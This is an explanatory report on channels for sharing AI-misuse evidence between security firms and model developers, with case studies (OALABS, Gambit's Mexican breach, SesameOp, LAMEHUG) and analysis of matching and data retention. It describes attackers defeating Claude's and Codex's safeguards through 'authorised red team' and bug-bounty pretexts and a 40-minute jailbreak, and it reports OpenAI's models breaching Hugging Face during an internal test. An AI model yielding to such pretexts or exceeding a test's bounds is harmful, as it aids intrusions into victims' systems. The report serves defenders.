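# Channels for sharing misuse evidence between security firms and AI model developers

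## What security firms see and what model developers see

People who break into computer networks now use commercial AI models for part of the work, and these attacks leave records in two places. The developer, which trains and runs the model, has the attacker's account and the text the attacker typed. The organisation under attack has its own machines' logs, which it often hires a security firm to read. Both sets of records describe the same events, but usually nobody holds both.

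Sharing misuse evidence starts on the victim's side, when a security firm finds signs that an attacker used a certain model and tells the developer. The developer can then combine this evidence with what it can see itself to look for the account behind the attack, close it, and perhaps find other victims of the same person.

### One intrusion, two sets of records

*Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, published by OALABS Research in June 2026, describes an attacker whose activity was unusually well documented. A friend of the firm had discovered the intruder on a server and downloaded the intruder's working directory before cleaning the machine. The directory held traces of break-ins at at least 14 companies and more than 1,000 sessions with two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A coding agent is a program through which a model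 runs commands on a computer, reads the results and decides what to run next. *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, from Help Net Security, reports that the attacker needed little knowledge. The prompts were often as vague as "recon this", and the agent researched the exposed services, wrote the code to exploit them, checked that it had access and collected the data.

The agent program runs on a machine the attacker controls, but the model runs on the developer's servers. At every turn, the program sends the developer the conversation so far, including the output of the last command, and gets back the next action. The developer therefore has something close to a transcript. The victim sees only the effects of the commands, and the traffic from the attacker's machine may contain no sign of a model.

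The table shows a simplified version of this attacker's routine against one company. The middle column applies only if the developer still has the session. Developers delete prompts and outputs after a set time (the retention period). The right-hand column lists what an ordinary company's logs would contain.

| Step | Developer's records | Victim's systems |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker claims to be running an authorised test, names the company and types "recon this" | Account, time, connecting address, full text of the prompt | Nothing |
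| The agent scans the company's public machines | Each command, and the results the agent sent back | Requests from an unknown address, among many other scans |
| The agent writes an exploit for a flaw it has found | Every draft and error message, any refusal | Nothing, or a few failed attempts |
| The agent runs the exploit and gets in | The command, and the reply confirming access | The malicious request, new processes, any file left behind |
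| The agent gathers passwords and databases | The commands, and whatever part of the data the agent read | Which accounts and databases the intruder opened, and when |
| The agent copies the data out | The transfer command | Volume, time and destination of the traffic |
| The attacker asks what the data is worth | The question and the price estimates | Nothing |

Claude and Codex issued most of their policy blocks at the last step, when the attacker wanted to make money from the stolen material. The developers therefore got their clearest warning after the theft, when the victim could not see the attacker's activity.

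If an attacker runs an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) on private hardware, no developer has records of that use to look up.

### What each side lacks

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes what the victim of an attack can see. In July 2026 the company, which hosts AI models and datasets, detected an intruder in its production systems. It used a log of more than 17,000 events to rebuild the timeline, identify which credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. It concluded that an autonomous agent had carried out the intrusion, but it could not tell which model drove the agent, or even whether it was a hosted model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight model.

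Five days later, it emerged that OpenAI's own models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test of their hacking ability, as The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. This was an accident, not misuse by a customer, but the two companies still had to discover that they were looking at the same event. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives the sequence. On 17 July, OpenAI read about the break-in and contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI received an internal alert about a test run but did not at first connect it to the break-in. On 20 July, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the models had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its clean-up, and that its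 investigation had turned up the same outside account and an OpenAI hostname. *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, from the SANS Internet Storm Center, described the two public disclosures as one intrusion seen "from opposite ends". The attack had started on OpenAI's own machines, which gave it an advantage that a developer lacks against a real criminal.

Developers usually have the opposite problem. A transcript can show in detail what an attacker did with the model, but it ends where the model's part ends. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic could tell that one attacker took roughly three hours to get from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud. For influence operations, however, Anthropic writes that its visibility ends once they go live, and that it then relies on outside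 research. Developers can see more of the results of an intrusion, because the output of commands comes back to the model. Even so, Anthropic reports some results only as the attackers' own claims, including one group's claim that it could control the electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. Cisco Talos describes the same limit in *Keep going bro, you've got this*, for which its researchers read chat logs recovered from a bulk-mail operator. The logs confirmed that the model had drafted a set of campaign emails, but not that anybody had sent them.

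A single developer may also have only part of the evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that attackers seldom keep to one platform and sometimes use different models at different stages of their work.

The account, which seems to be the developer's best evidence, may belong to the wrong person. Programs connect to a model with an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to the developer, and criminals steal these keys. Anthropic describes one hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, rotating among them so that the traffic blended in with the owners'. In the OALABS case, the attacker had copied a web programmer's entire Claude installation, and the logs contain both people's activity.

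Sometimes all the victim needs to add is whether it authorised the attack. Attackers get past safeguards mostly by saying that they have permission. The OALABS attacker described everything as an authorised "red team" exercise, meaning a mock attack that a company commissions against itself, and in more than 1,000 sessions the two agents raised ten policy violations between them. In a September 2025 espionage campaign, according to Anthropic, the attackers told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security company and fed it the attack in small, innocent-looking pieces. The developer's staff can't easily check such a story from the transcript, and OALABS Research doubts that even humans can reliably tell real exercises from crime.

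The division has exceptions, nearly all of which depend on careless attackers. Coding agents keep prompt logs on the machines where they run, and Talos based its whole study on logs that attackers had left behind. The agents keep account details too, and SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026) lists files where Claude Code and Codex may store access tokens and account identifiers. In August 2026, Satter reported for Reuters that the startup Gambit Security had found 28 chat sessions on a server that a ransomware gang called Aur0ra had exposed by mistake. Gambit did not name the victims, but Reuters identified six of them from the chats. The gang had used Cursor, a coding assistant that, according to Gambit, was running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. This case involves a third party because Cursor ran the service and Anthropic supplied the model. If a security firm writes only to Anthropic, Anthropic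 may be unable to tell which Cursor user was responsible.

### The investigators' vocabulary

An indicator is a concrete trace of an attack that others can search for, such as an internet address, an API key or a file hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents). Tactics are an attacker's aims at each stage, such as getting in or stealing passwords, and techniques are the ways of achieving them, such as phishing. Developers also use these categories. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises how Anthropic used them to sort the behaviour of 832 banned accounts. Techniques tend to stay useful for longer than indicators, and AI is increasing the difference. One Russian espionage group in Anthropic's September report had AI agents that rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it, which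 left the old file hash of little use.

Senders use the Traffic Light Protocol to mark how widely information may be shared. Its labels run from red (for the individual recipients only) through amber and green to clear (no restriction). The labels do not help separate the victim's details from the attacker's. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026), a study of language models that process threat reports, points out that an incident report contains machine names, addresses and accounts belonging to both, and that they look alike.

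### What counts as misuse evidence

Misuse evidence is material from an attack suggesting that someone used a particular AI model or account to carry it out. People easily confuse it with three other kinds of report, which either don't involve an attack or don't link one to a particular model or account.

A software vulnerability report describes a mistake in code, whether or not anyone has exploited it. In an example SANS gives from early 2026, the security firm Check Point found that the closed environment where ChatGPT runs code still allowed one kind of outgoing traffic, which was enough to smuggle data out. Check Point told OpenAI privately, OpenAI deployed a fix on 20 February, and there was no evidence that anyone had abused the flaw. Such a fix protects every user. Misuse evidence usually concerns someone using a working product to commit a crime, so the developer has to find that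 person's account.

A report of a flaw in a model's safeguards comes closer. The typical flaw is a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets the model to do what its developer meant it to refuse. Anyone can try a jailbreak from a test account without harming anyone or committing a crime. The OALABS logs contain both a safeguard weakness, the "authorised exercise" story, and misuse evidence, the sessions and the stolen installation. The developer needs to treat them separately, because banning the account doesn't stop the next attacker from using the story, and the data already stolen remains a problem even if the model is trained to reject it.

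The third is a formal incident report to an authority. Here the clearest treatment is the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), which the Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, published in May. It separates three activities:

- Information sharing is an ongoing exchange in many directions among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It rests on trust.
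- Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated government body after an event that meets set criteria. It runs one way, and usually a law or order requires it.
- Incident response is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it, in real time.

A security firm that sends a developer the address of an attacker's server some weeks after the event is sharing information. If the intruder is still inside and the developer closes the account that night, the same message is part of incident response. Notifying an authority is a separate step, which Hugging Face, for instance, also took by going to law enforcement. The Frontier Model Forum keeps sharing and reporting apart because companies will share less if taking part in a sharing scheme can trigger a legal duty to report. The Forum runs a sharing agreement among its members and stated in slides for a US government workshop,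 two days after the brief, that it has no role in mandatory reporting.

The scheme fits this subject imperfectly because the Forum centred it on developers. Its definition of sharing does not name security firms, although the brief says cybersecurity expertise can add a good deal. In its account of incident response, the affected developer leads, but when a criminal uses a model to rob a company, the affected party is the company.

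### Two borderline cases

Security firms sometimes find malware that merely looks machine-written. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026), a report for the security firm Sysdig, describes one break-in. According to Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes*, the researchers inferred the use of a language model from the speed of the attack, invented Amazon account numbers such as 123456789012, and references to code repositories that do not exist. The inference is plausible but not certain, because that number is also a common placeholder in Amazon's documentation and a hurried human could have copied it. Even if the inference is right, it does not identify a model or an account, so a security firm with only this information would not know which developer to contact. The information does not meet the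 definition of misuse evidence, though it could support other material that does.

Talos found the reverse situation on the server of a Turkish-speaking criminal who had planted cryptocurrency miners on other people's machines. The server contained many AI sessions, but none of the recovered conversations showed the model being used to make or spread the miners. A model developer could look for this user, but the sessions are linked to the attack only by being on the attacker's server. A firm that shares this as evidence of misuse should say how weak it is.

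A stolen API key in a criminal's files is harder to classify. It belongs to a specific account, which meets half of the definition of misuse evidence, but it may not have been used in an attack. According to Anthropic, criminals can sell stolen AI credentials, use them to get computing power at someone else's expense, and hide their activity under the owner's name. A key on a price list may never have been used to send a malicious prompt, whereas one in the settings of an attack tool very likely has. The security firm often cannot tell from the files, because the developer holds the record of how the key was used. A key by itself is therefore evidence of theft, which is reason enough to report it so that someone can cancel it. It becomes misuse evidence once the surrounding files or the developer's records connect it with an attack. In either case, the account holder is probably another victim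 rather than the suspect.

### The usual direction

Most of the publicly visible sharing comes from developers. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists seven OpenAI reports on malicious use between February 2024 and June 2025, and OpenAI has continued the series since. Anthropic's September 2026 report includes attackers' internet addresses and domains for defenders to search for. Developers publish these reports after they have found the accounts involved, and they choose what to disclose.

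Much less is public about the evidence that developers receive. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists "intelligence partners" among its sources of leads, alongside its own detection tools and public material, but doesn't say who they are or what they send. In one case in the September report, a tip from INPACT's All Eyes on Wagner project, which investigates the Russian mercenary group, led Anthropic to an account that was producing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. The project's reporting also independently confirmed who was behind it, and Anthropic removed the account.

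## Which evidence a developer can act on

The tip from All Eyes on Wagner was useful because Anthropic could match it to an account. Matching means finding the account or session in a developer's records that corresponds to outside evidence. An API key leads to one account immediately, while a script that only looks machine-written could have come from any model or from none. Other evidence falls between these extremes. From easiest to hardest to match, it includes saved logs, prompts stored inside malware, and times and internet addresses.

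### API keys and account names

Defenders find API keys in attackers' scripts and settings files, and sometimes in malware. Some malware calls a model while it runs and carries out the commands the model returns. SentinelOne's *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys* points out that such malware has to contain its prompts and a means of access to the model, such as a key, and that it may stop working if the model developer cancels the key.

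The developer only has to look up the key or account name in its account records. This should work even after the developer has deleted the text of the sessions.

SentinelLABS, SentinelOne's research team, tested how well keys work for finding such malware. Anthropic's current keys all begin with the same characters, and OpenAI's contain the word "OpenAI" in encoded form. The team searched for these patterns in a year of files on VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files for checking. It found more than 7,000 files containing more than 6,000 different keys, and almost all of the files were harmless. About half were Android apps. The keys were probably there because of programmers' mistakes, accidental leaks and ignorance of the risk.

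The team found one program, which it named MalTerminal, that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to write ransomware or code for controlling a machine remotely. The program used an OpenAI web address that went out of service in November 2023, so it may be the earliest known malware of its kind. The team found no sign that anyone had used it on a victim, and thought it could be a researcher's demonstration.

A developer could run the same search and automatically revoke every key it finds. This is reasonable even when the leak was innocent, because anyone who has the file can use the key, and the owner can create a new one. Closing the accounts automatically would be much harder to justify, since nearly all of them belong to careless programmers.

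Developers may already revoke keys this way. *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* (Fishbein, 2026) describes a similar search by the security firm Intezer that found 647 keys. About 99.5% no longer worked. The three that did came from recently uploaded Android apps, and the researchers reported the keys to Google, which had issued them. Fishbein infers that developers scan VirusTotal and revoke the keys they find. However, most of the files were old, so some of the keys may have expired or been replaced by their owners.

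Revoking a key is less simple during an attack, because the attacker notices and switches to another key. LAMEHUG, malware that Ukraine's national response team reported in July 2025, had 284 keys across its samples, according to SentinelOne, so revoking one would have achieved little. The developer should then save the recent records of all the affected accounts before revoking the keys together.

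Even a key found inside malware may not have been used in the attack. Fishbein found AI keys in three copies of a password-stealing tool. Another file held keys for three different services, which looked more like data stolen from a programmer's computer than part of a working program. A security firm should therefore tell the developer where in the file it found the key and whether any code uses it.

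The firm should also say whether it has tried the key. The Intezer researchers checked theirs with a small request that sent no prompt, but even such a request may appear alongside the attacker's in the developer's records.

### Saved conversation and agent logs

The logs in the OALABS and Talos cases came from attackers' servers, but a victim's computer may also contain similar logs. QUIETVAULT, a program that steals programmers' credentials, uses whatever AI command-line tool the victim has installed for part of its search. That tool's logs may contain the malicious prompts, which will have been sent from the victim's account.

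If a log includes a session or account identifier, the developer can look it up the same way it would look up a key. Otherwise, it can search its stored prompts for a distinctive passage from the log. A long instruction with the attacker's spelling mistakes is close to unique, and a timestamp narrows the search further.

The developer can also compare the log with its own copy of the session. A log on a seized server is an ordinary text file, so the attacker could have edited or planted it. Once the developer has deleted its copy, it has to rely on the security firm's account of where the log came from.

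The model named in a log may not be the one the attacker used. Criminals sell chatbots under names such as WormGPT, and SentinelOne reports that many of these are ChatGPT with extra instructions meant to get around its safeguards. The log of a WormGPT session may therefore match an OpenAI account, but that account would belong to the seller, and finding the buyer would require the seller's records.

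### Prompts stored inside malware

A prompt inside malware is usually a fixed sentence that the program sends from every machine it infects. The SentinelLABS team searched files for the typical structure of prompts, then had a language model score each prompt for malicious intent. The team found many offensive tools this way, including programs that write attack code and one that inserts security flaws into working software.

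LAMEHUG's prompts were only lightly disguised. Simonovich (2025) decoded them and published the text in *Cato CTRL Threat Research*. One was a request for commands to collect details of the computer and its network, and another was a request for commands to copy the user's documents into one folder. Each ended with an instruction to return only commands.

A developer that has the exact wording of a prompt used by malware can search its stored prompts and find every account that sent it. It can also check new requests for that wording as they arrive, even if it doesn't store them afterwards. A sample from one victim might therefore reveal other victims of the same malware.

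A search for an attacker's prompts will return fewer false matches if it covers only the period before the prompts were published. Splunk, another security company, worked out what LAMEHUG did by intercepting the model's replies to its prompts, and the requests sent in this kind of analysis are identical to the attacker's. Once a prompt is published, anyone can also paste it into a model to see what happens. Avoiding these false matches is one reason to tell the developer before publishing.

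A prompt that looks malicious may come from researchers. PromptLock, which the security firm ESET announced as the first AI-powered ransomware, turned out to be a university project.

### Times and internet addresses

A company's network logs may record when one of its machines contacted a model service. Encryption normally hides what the machine sent, so the developer has to search its own records by time, address and perhaps the amount of data transferred.

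How useful an IP address is to the developer depends on which machine called the model. If malware on the victim's computer made the call, the developer's records should contain the victim's own public address, which the victim can state exactly. If the attacker ran an agent elsewhere, the victim sees the address the attack came from. The developer will have that address only if the agent also contacted the model from it, but attackers often route their attacks through other people's machines.

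An office may have hundreds of employees behind one public IP address, many of them using the same model for work. SentinelOne warns that malware's requests are hard to tell apart from this ordinary traffic.

Traffic that looks like model use may not involve a model. Akamai, a network security company, found malware that contacted a web address ending in the same path that OpenAI and many other services use for chat requests. The messages contained no API key, model name or conversation. They carried disguised data to the attacker's server, which sent back commands. A firm that checked only the path would have reported model misuse that probably hadn't occurred. The SesameOp backdoor, by contrast, did use OpenAI's service to control infected machines.

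Even a precise timestamp may not match a successful request in the model developer's records. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined malware that writes a model's reply to a file on the victim's desktop, with the time to the second. If the call to the model fails, the program writes a default phrase instead. The log line that Unit 42 published contains this phrase, so the call may have failed.

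### Text or code that only resembles a model's output

Defenders find this kind of material in phishing emails, scripts and ransom notes. A developer could search its stored outputs for the same text, but the attacker has often changed it. SentinelOne's researchers observed that criminals appear to rework model-written malware by hand before using it.

Even unaltered output may be too ordinary to match. LAMEHUG used its model to produce standard Windows commands for listing running programs and network settings. In eSecurity Planet's *APT28's Toolkit*, Süleyman Özarslan of Picus Security called the design "arguably the most inefficient malware design I've seen in years", because the attackers could have written these commands into the program. Many administrators use the same commands every day, so finding them on a victim's machine doesn't show where they came from.

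A long, unusual passage is worth sending to the developer, since the attacker may have copied it unchanged from the model's output, but a general impression that the code looks machine-made, as in the Sysdig case, is not.

### How many false matches to expect

The numbers in this example are invented. A model service handles 1 billion requests a day. A security firm recovers part of a prompt from a victim's machine and sends it to the developer, which searches for similar text. The search wrongly picks out one in every 100,000 unrelated requests.

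Over a full day, this gives 1,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 10,000 false matches, far too many to investigate. If the firm can place the request within a two-minute window, the developer needs to search only 1/720 of the day's traffic, or about 1.4 million requests. If the firm also knows that the request came from a country that accounts for 2% of traffic, about 28,000 requests remain.

| What the firm knows | Requests to search | Expected false matches |
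|---|---|---|
| Text and date | 1 billion | 10,000 |
| Text and a two-minute window | 1.4 million | 14 |
| Text, a two-minute window and the country | 28,000 | 0.3 |
| Text, a 12-minute window and the country | 167,000 | 1.7 |

If false matches occur independently and average 0.3 per search, about a quarter of searches will return at least one. The developer would therefore be wrong to ban an account on a match alone, but it can easily have someone look at one or two sessions.

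In the last row, the clock on the victim's machine could be five minutes fast or slow, so the window grows from two minutes to 12 and the expected number of false matches grows sixfold. A firm that checks the clock and states the time zone saves the developer much of the work of ruling out false matches.

A second event helps even more than knowing the country. If the same malware called the model again an hour later, the developer can repeat the two-minute search and keep only the accounts that appear in both results. Two sets of 14 unrelated requests, spread over millions of accounts, will rarely have an account in common. But a company that sends 5% of all traffic through one account would produce a false match in about half of all two-minute windows, so it would often appear in both results.

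The calculation also assumes that the attacker's request is among those searched. If the attacker connected through another country, filtering by country removes the one correct match. The developer may also have already deleted the request.

### When the developer no longer has the text

Developers delete most prompts and outputs within weeks. The table gives the retention terms, as of late 2026, for companies that connect their own programs to a model. The terms come from OpenAI's developer documentation and three Anthropic documents, *API and data retention*, *Covered Models* and *How long do you store my organization's data?*. "Covered Models" is Anthropic's name for its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2.

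| Arrangement | How long the text lasts | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | Up to 30 days in the logs for detecting abuse | Longer if the law requires it, or to protect OpenAI's services or other people from harm; some features store text until the customer deletes it |
| OpenAI, zero data retention | No text in the abuse logs | Some features still store data; OpenAI may withdraw the arrangement for particular models to investigate severe risks |
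| Anthropic, standard | Up to 30 days | Longer to enforce its usage policy or comply with the law |
| Anthropic, Covered Models | At least 30 days | Longer during a safety investigation; some customers have zero retention |
| Anthropic, older zero-retention agreements | No storage after the model has replied | Up to two years if automated systems flag the session |

For Anthropic's other models, the text may be gone well before the 30 days end. According to *API and data retention*, Anthropic does not keep conversations by default unless they involve a Covered Model or a feature that needs storage.

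Thirty days is short for an investigation. A victim may discover an intrusion weeks after it began, and the security firm then needs time to read the logs. The exceptions don't help much, because they mostly preserve sessions the developer has already found suspicious. An outside report is most valuable for the sessions the developer missed, and the developer deletes those on schedule.

A firm should therefore send keys and times as soon as it has them and leave the full analysis for later. Both developers allow themselves to keep data longer to deal with misuse, so an early message gives them a reason to save the relevant records.

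Zero data retention means the developer does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after handling a request. Anthropic still keeps the results of its automated safety checks on these customers' requests, which might show that a session looked like an attack but not what the user typed.

These terms changed several times in 2026. In June, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' data retention for its most capable models, arguing that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Businesses with strict confidentiality rules objected, and *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the models. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced a system in which software looks for patterns across a customer's sessions, but OpenAI's staff see only the type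 and severity of a suspected problem. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* described a system that can store the monitoring data in the customer's cloud account and send warnings to the customer's staff, with no review by Anthropic employees.

Both systems make it easier for a developer to notice misuse on its own without keeping text. They also make it harder to follow up outside reports, because the developer may be able to identify the account but not read the session, and then has to ask the customer for the text. OpenAI expects that customers may choose to share content to support an investigation into confirmed abuse. A customer whose key was stolen has good reason to share it, but one whose employee carried out the attack may be less willing.

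### When another company runs the service

Many customers reach a model through a cloud company, which then holds the account and often the text. With Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, Amazon handles the data, and stored prompts stay in its environment even for Covered Models. *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* (Singh, 2025) described a similar arrangement for OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure cloud, where Microsoft kept prompts for up to 30 days and OpenAI had no access to them. A security firm that reports misuse of Claude on Bedrock only to Anthropic is probably reporting it to the wrong company.

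Sometimes neither the cloud company nor the model developer has the text of a customer's exchanges with a model. DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company, does not store what its customers' agents send to or receive from OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. It uses OpenAI's models under zero data retention, so OpenAI doesn't keep the text in its abuse logs either. DigitalOcean should still know which customer was responsible for misuse, and it can close the account.

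Other intermediaries exist partly to hide the customer. Fishbein describes services that accept cryptocurrency without identity checks and then pay for an account with a model developer. The developer can match the evidence to the account and ban it, but the attacker can cheaply buy another, and the payment trail ends at the intermediary. Free accounts have a similar weakness, because many require only a throwaway email address.

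The evidence often shows which company to contact. The web address that a program calls belongs to whoever runs the service, which may not be the company that trained the model. A report should include the full address, even if the security firm is sure which model the attacker used.

### When the key's owner is a victim

Banning the owner of a stolen API key would cut off an innocent customer and leave the attacker free to use another stolen key. The better response is to revoke the key, tell the owner, and separate the owner's activity from the attacker's. The owner can identify which sessions are genuine. The rest may share an IP address or a style of prompt that the developer can look for in other accounts.

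An attacker can use a company's API key without stealing or seeing it. Some companies run a proxy, a server that holds their keys and passes requests on to several developers. Intezer's scan found proxies open to anyone on the internet, with working keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When an attacker uses one, the developer sees only requests from a paying customer's server. The attacker's address, if it was recorded, is in the proxy's logs. To find the attacker, the developer or the security firm needs help from the company that runs the proxy, which may not know it is open.

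### Open-weight models and the LAMEHUG case

PromptLock ran gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on the infected computer, so OpenAI would have had no usage records to match against a report. OpenAI could still learn from a report what people do with the model, which might affect how it trains the next one.

The LAMEHUG malware is a harder case because it used an open-weight model through a hosting service. On 10 July 2025, Ukraine's national response team, CERT-UA, received reports of emails that impersonated ministry officials. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the emails came from compromised accounts and went to government bodies. The attachment contained LAMEHUG, which sent its stored prompts to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud, and ran the commands the model returned. CERT-UA attributed the campaign with moderate confidence to APT28,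 a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence.

Published analyses differ on whether the malware contains embedded keys. SentinelOne counted 284 keys for Hugging Face, the hosting company, and traced them to a collection of stolen credentials that leaked in 2023. Simonovich counted about 270. Fishbein, relying on Splunk's analysis, lists the malware as having no embedded key, but adds that nobody has established how it got access. The evidence for embedded keys is more convincing because two firms found a similar number in the samples.

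At least four parties could have received a report:

- Alibaba trained the model, but it had published the files and was not running the service that LAMEHUG called. It had no account to find.
- Hugging Face had issued the keys. It could revoke them and identify their owners. However, Hugging Face's *Security & Compliance* states that the company does not store requests or replies when it passes them to another host, and that its debugging logs, which last up to 30 days, contain no user data or keys.
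- Hyperbolic, an outside hosting company, appears in the web address that Simonovich lists for the text requests. It probably ran the model, so any surviving copy of the prompts was most likely there, subject to its own retention policy. It may have seen Hugging Face as its customer and not the owner of each key.
- The owners of the keys could check their accounts for activity that was not theirs. They were probably victims of the 2023 leak and knew nothing about the attack.

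Hugging Face was the most useful first recipient, because revoking all the keys at once could have stopped the malware on every infected machine from getting new commands. Hyperbolic needed to be notified at the same time, before it deleted any prompts. The prompts could have helped identify other victims, because they came from infected computers whose addresses Hyperbolic or Hugging Face might have recorded. Neither company was likely to learn much about APT28, because it had used other people's keys and machines.

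## Direct reports from security firms to developers

Once a security firm knows which company to contact, it can write to them directly. Judging by the public cases, this is the most common way to share misuse evidence. It requires no membership or formal agreement, and neither company has to tell anyone else, so most of these exchanges probably never become public. Two cases, from 2025 and 2026, are documented well enough to follow from discovery to publication, although some of the most useful dates are missing.

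### SesameOp

In July 2025, Microsoft's incident responders were helping an organisation whose network had been compromised for several months. They found a backdoor, a program that lets an intruder keep control of a machine, and named it SesameOp. It received commands through OpenAI's Assistants API, which customers use to build their own AI assistants, rather than from a server run by the attacker, as most backdoors do. Defenders can look for traffic to an attacker's server, but SesameOp's traffic went to an address that many companies contact every day.

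The interface let a customer store messages and create named objects. The attacker and the malware used one account as a shared mailbox:

1. The malware read an OpenAI API key from its own settings and used it to list the account's "vector stores", which normally hold a customer's documents. If none had the infected computer's name, the malware created one that did.
2. It listed the assistants in the account and read their descriptions. "SLEEP" told it to wait, and "Payload" meant that a command was ready.
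3. It fetched the message containing the command, deleted the message and the assistant, then decrypted the command and ran it.
4. It encrypted the result, posted it as a new message, and created an assistant with the description "Result" so that the attacker would know to collect it.

None of these steps needed a language model. Microsoft describes the case as misuse of built-in features, not a vulnerability or misconfiguration. A patch from OpenAI could not fix SesameOp, but the company was able to find the account.

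Microsoft's responders gave their findings to OpenAI, and the two companies investigated together. OpenAI identified an API key and an account that it believed the attackers had used, and disabled both. Its review found that the account had made only limited API calls and had not used any models. Microsoft could therefore tell that the attackers had not also used this account to get a model's help with the intrusion, though they could have had other accounts.

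Microsoft and OpenAI had the means to learn more. The malware wrote computer names in Base64, which anyone can decode, so the account's vector stores may have provided a list of infected machines, possibly at several organisations. Microsoft also had the private key for decrypting the attacker's commands, because the malware contained it, and OpenAI's servers would have held any commands that the malware had not yet collected and deleted. The companies probably could not have decrypted the results, because the malware contained only the public key used to encrypt them. Microsoft does not mention in its report whether anyone made these checks or warned other victims.

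### The Mexican government breach

In February 2026, the Israeli startup Gambit Security announced that someone had used Claude and ChatGPT to break into Mexican government agencies and steal 150 gigabytes of data. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), Gambit's researchers were testing new ways to watch hackers online when they found publicly exposed evidence of several attacks, including long conversations with Claude about this one. Gambit later counted 1,088 prompts and 5,317 AI-executed commands in 34 sessions.

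The conversations showed how the attacker got past Claude's safeguards. The attacker first claimed to be working for a bug bounty, a reward for finding flaws in an organisation's systems. When the instructions included deleting logs, Claude objected that a legitimate tester needs to document the work. The attacker then stopped arguing and gave Claude a detailed playbook to follow, which worked. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of ... records* reports that getting past the safeguards took 40 minutes.

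Claude generated and ran about 75% of the remote hacking activity. The attacker also built a 17,550-line program that sent stolen data to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which produced 2,597 reports about 305 internal servers. The attacker then gave those reports to Claude. Each developer therefore had records of only part of the operation, while Gambit, which studied it from the attacker's side, could see how the parts were connected.

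Gambit contacted OpenAI, which banned the accounts and publicly thanked the firm for its "outreach". Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and also banned the accounts involved. Neither company has described what Gambit sent or how it found the accounts.

The parties disagree about how far the breach went. Gambit named the federal tax authority and the national electoral institute among the victims, along with several state governments, Mexico City's civil registry and Monterrey's water utility. The electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access in recent months. Jalisco's state government denied that its systems were breached and said that only federal networks were affected. The tax authority and several others did not immediately comment. Mexican officials had announced in December that they were investigating breaches at public institutions, but it is not clear whether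 they meant this attack.

Anthropic could probably help settle whether data came back from Jalisco's servers, because its records of the commands' output should show this if they survive. Anthropic's public statement confirms the misuse of its accounts but not Gambit's list of victims.

OpenAI's statement is also hard to reconcile with Gambit's findings. OpenAI said that its tools refused the attacker's attempts to break its rules, but Gambit describes a program that got thousands of reports out of GPT-4.1. Both could be true if OpenAI was referring only to requests for help with hacking. A request to summarise a server's contents may not look like an attack, especially when it comes from a program with no explanation of how the sender got the data.

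The other differences are smaller. Gambit's April report counts nine agencies. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools, Stealing 150GB of Data* (2026) counts at least ten, but it includes a financial institution, which may explain the extra one. Live Science attributes the attack to a small group, while Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* and Gambit itself describe a single operator. The first news reports said the activity lasted about a month from December, but later ones say it continued until mid-February.

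### The missing dates

| Step | SesameOp | Mexican government breach |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Several months before discovery; no start date given | Late December 2025 to mid-February 2026 |
| Discovery by the security firm | July 2025; no day given | No date given |
| Notice to the developer | No date given | No date given for either developer |
| Matching | No date given | No date given for either developer |
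| Action | OpenAI disabled a key and an account; no date given | Both developers banned accounts by 25 February 2026; no exact dates given |
| Result returned to the firm | OpenAI described the account's activity; no date given | No private reply on record; public statements on 25 February |
| Publication | 3 November 2025 | Blog post on 24 February 2026; technical report on 10 April |

Both records give publication dates, but neither gives the date when Microsoft notified OpenAI or when OpenAI disabled the key, so they don't show how well the channel worked. Microsoft published 95 to 125 days after the discovery of SesameOp, depending on the day in July. OpenAI may have disabled the key within hours of hearing from Microsoft, or Microsoft may not have written until October. The malware could have kept receiving commands while the key worked, at least on machines that Microsoft's responders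 had not cleaned.

In the Mexican case, the missing dates make it impossible to tell whether the bans stopped the attack. Anthropic said it had "disrupted the activity". If the activity lasted about a month, as Gambit first reported, it may have been over before anyone contacted Anthropic. If it lasted until mid-February, the bans may have ended it.

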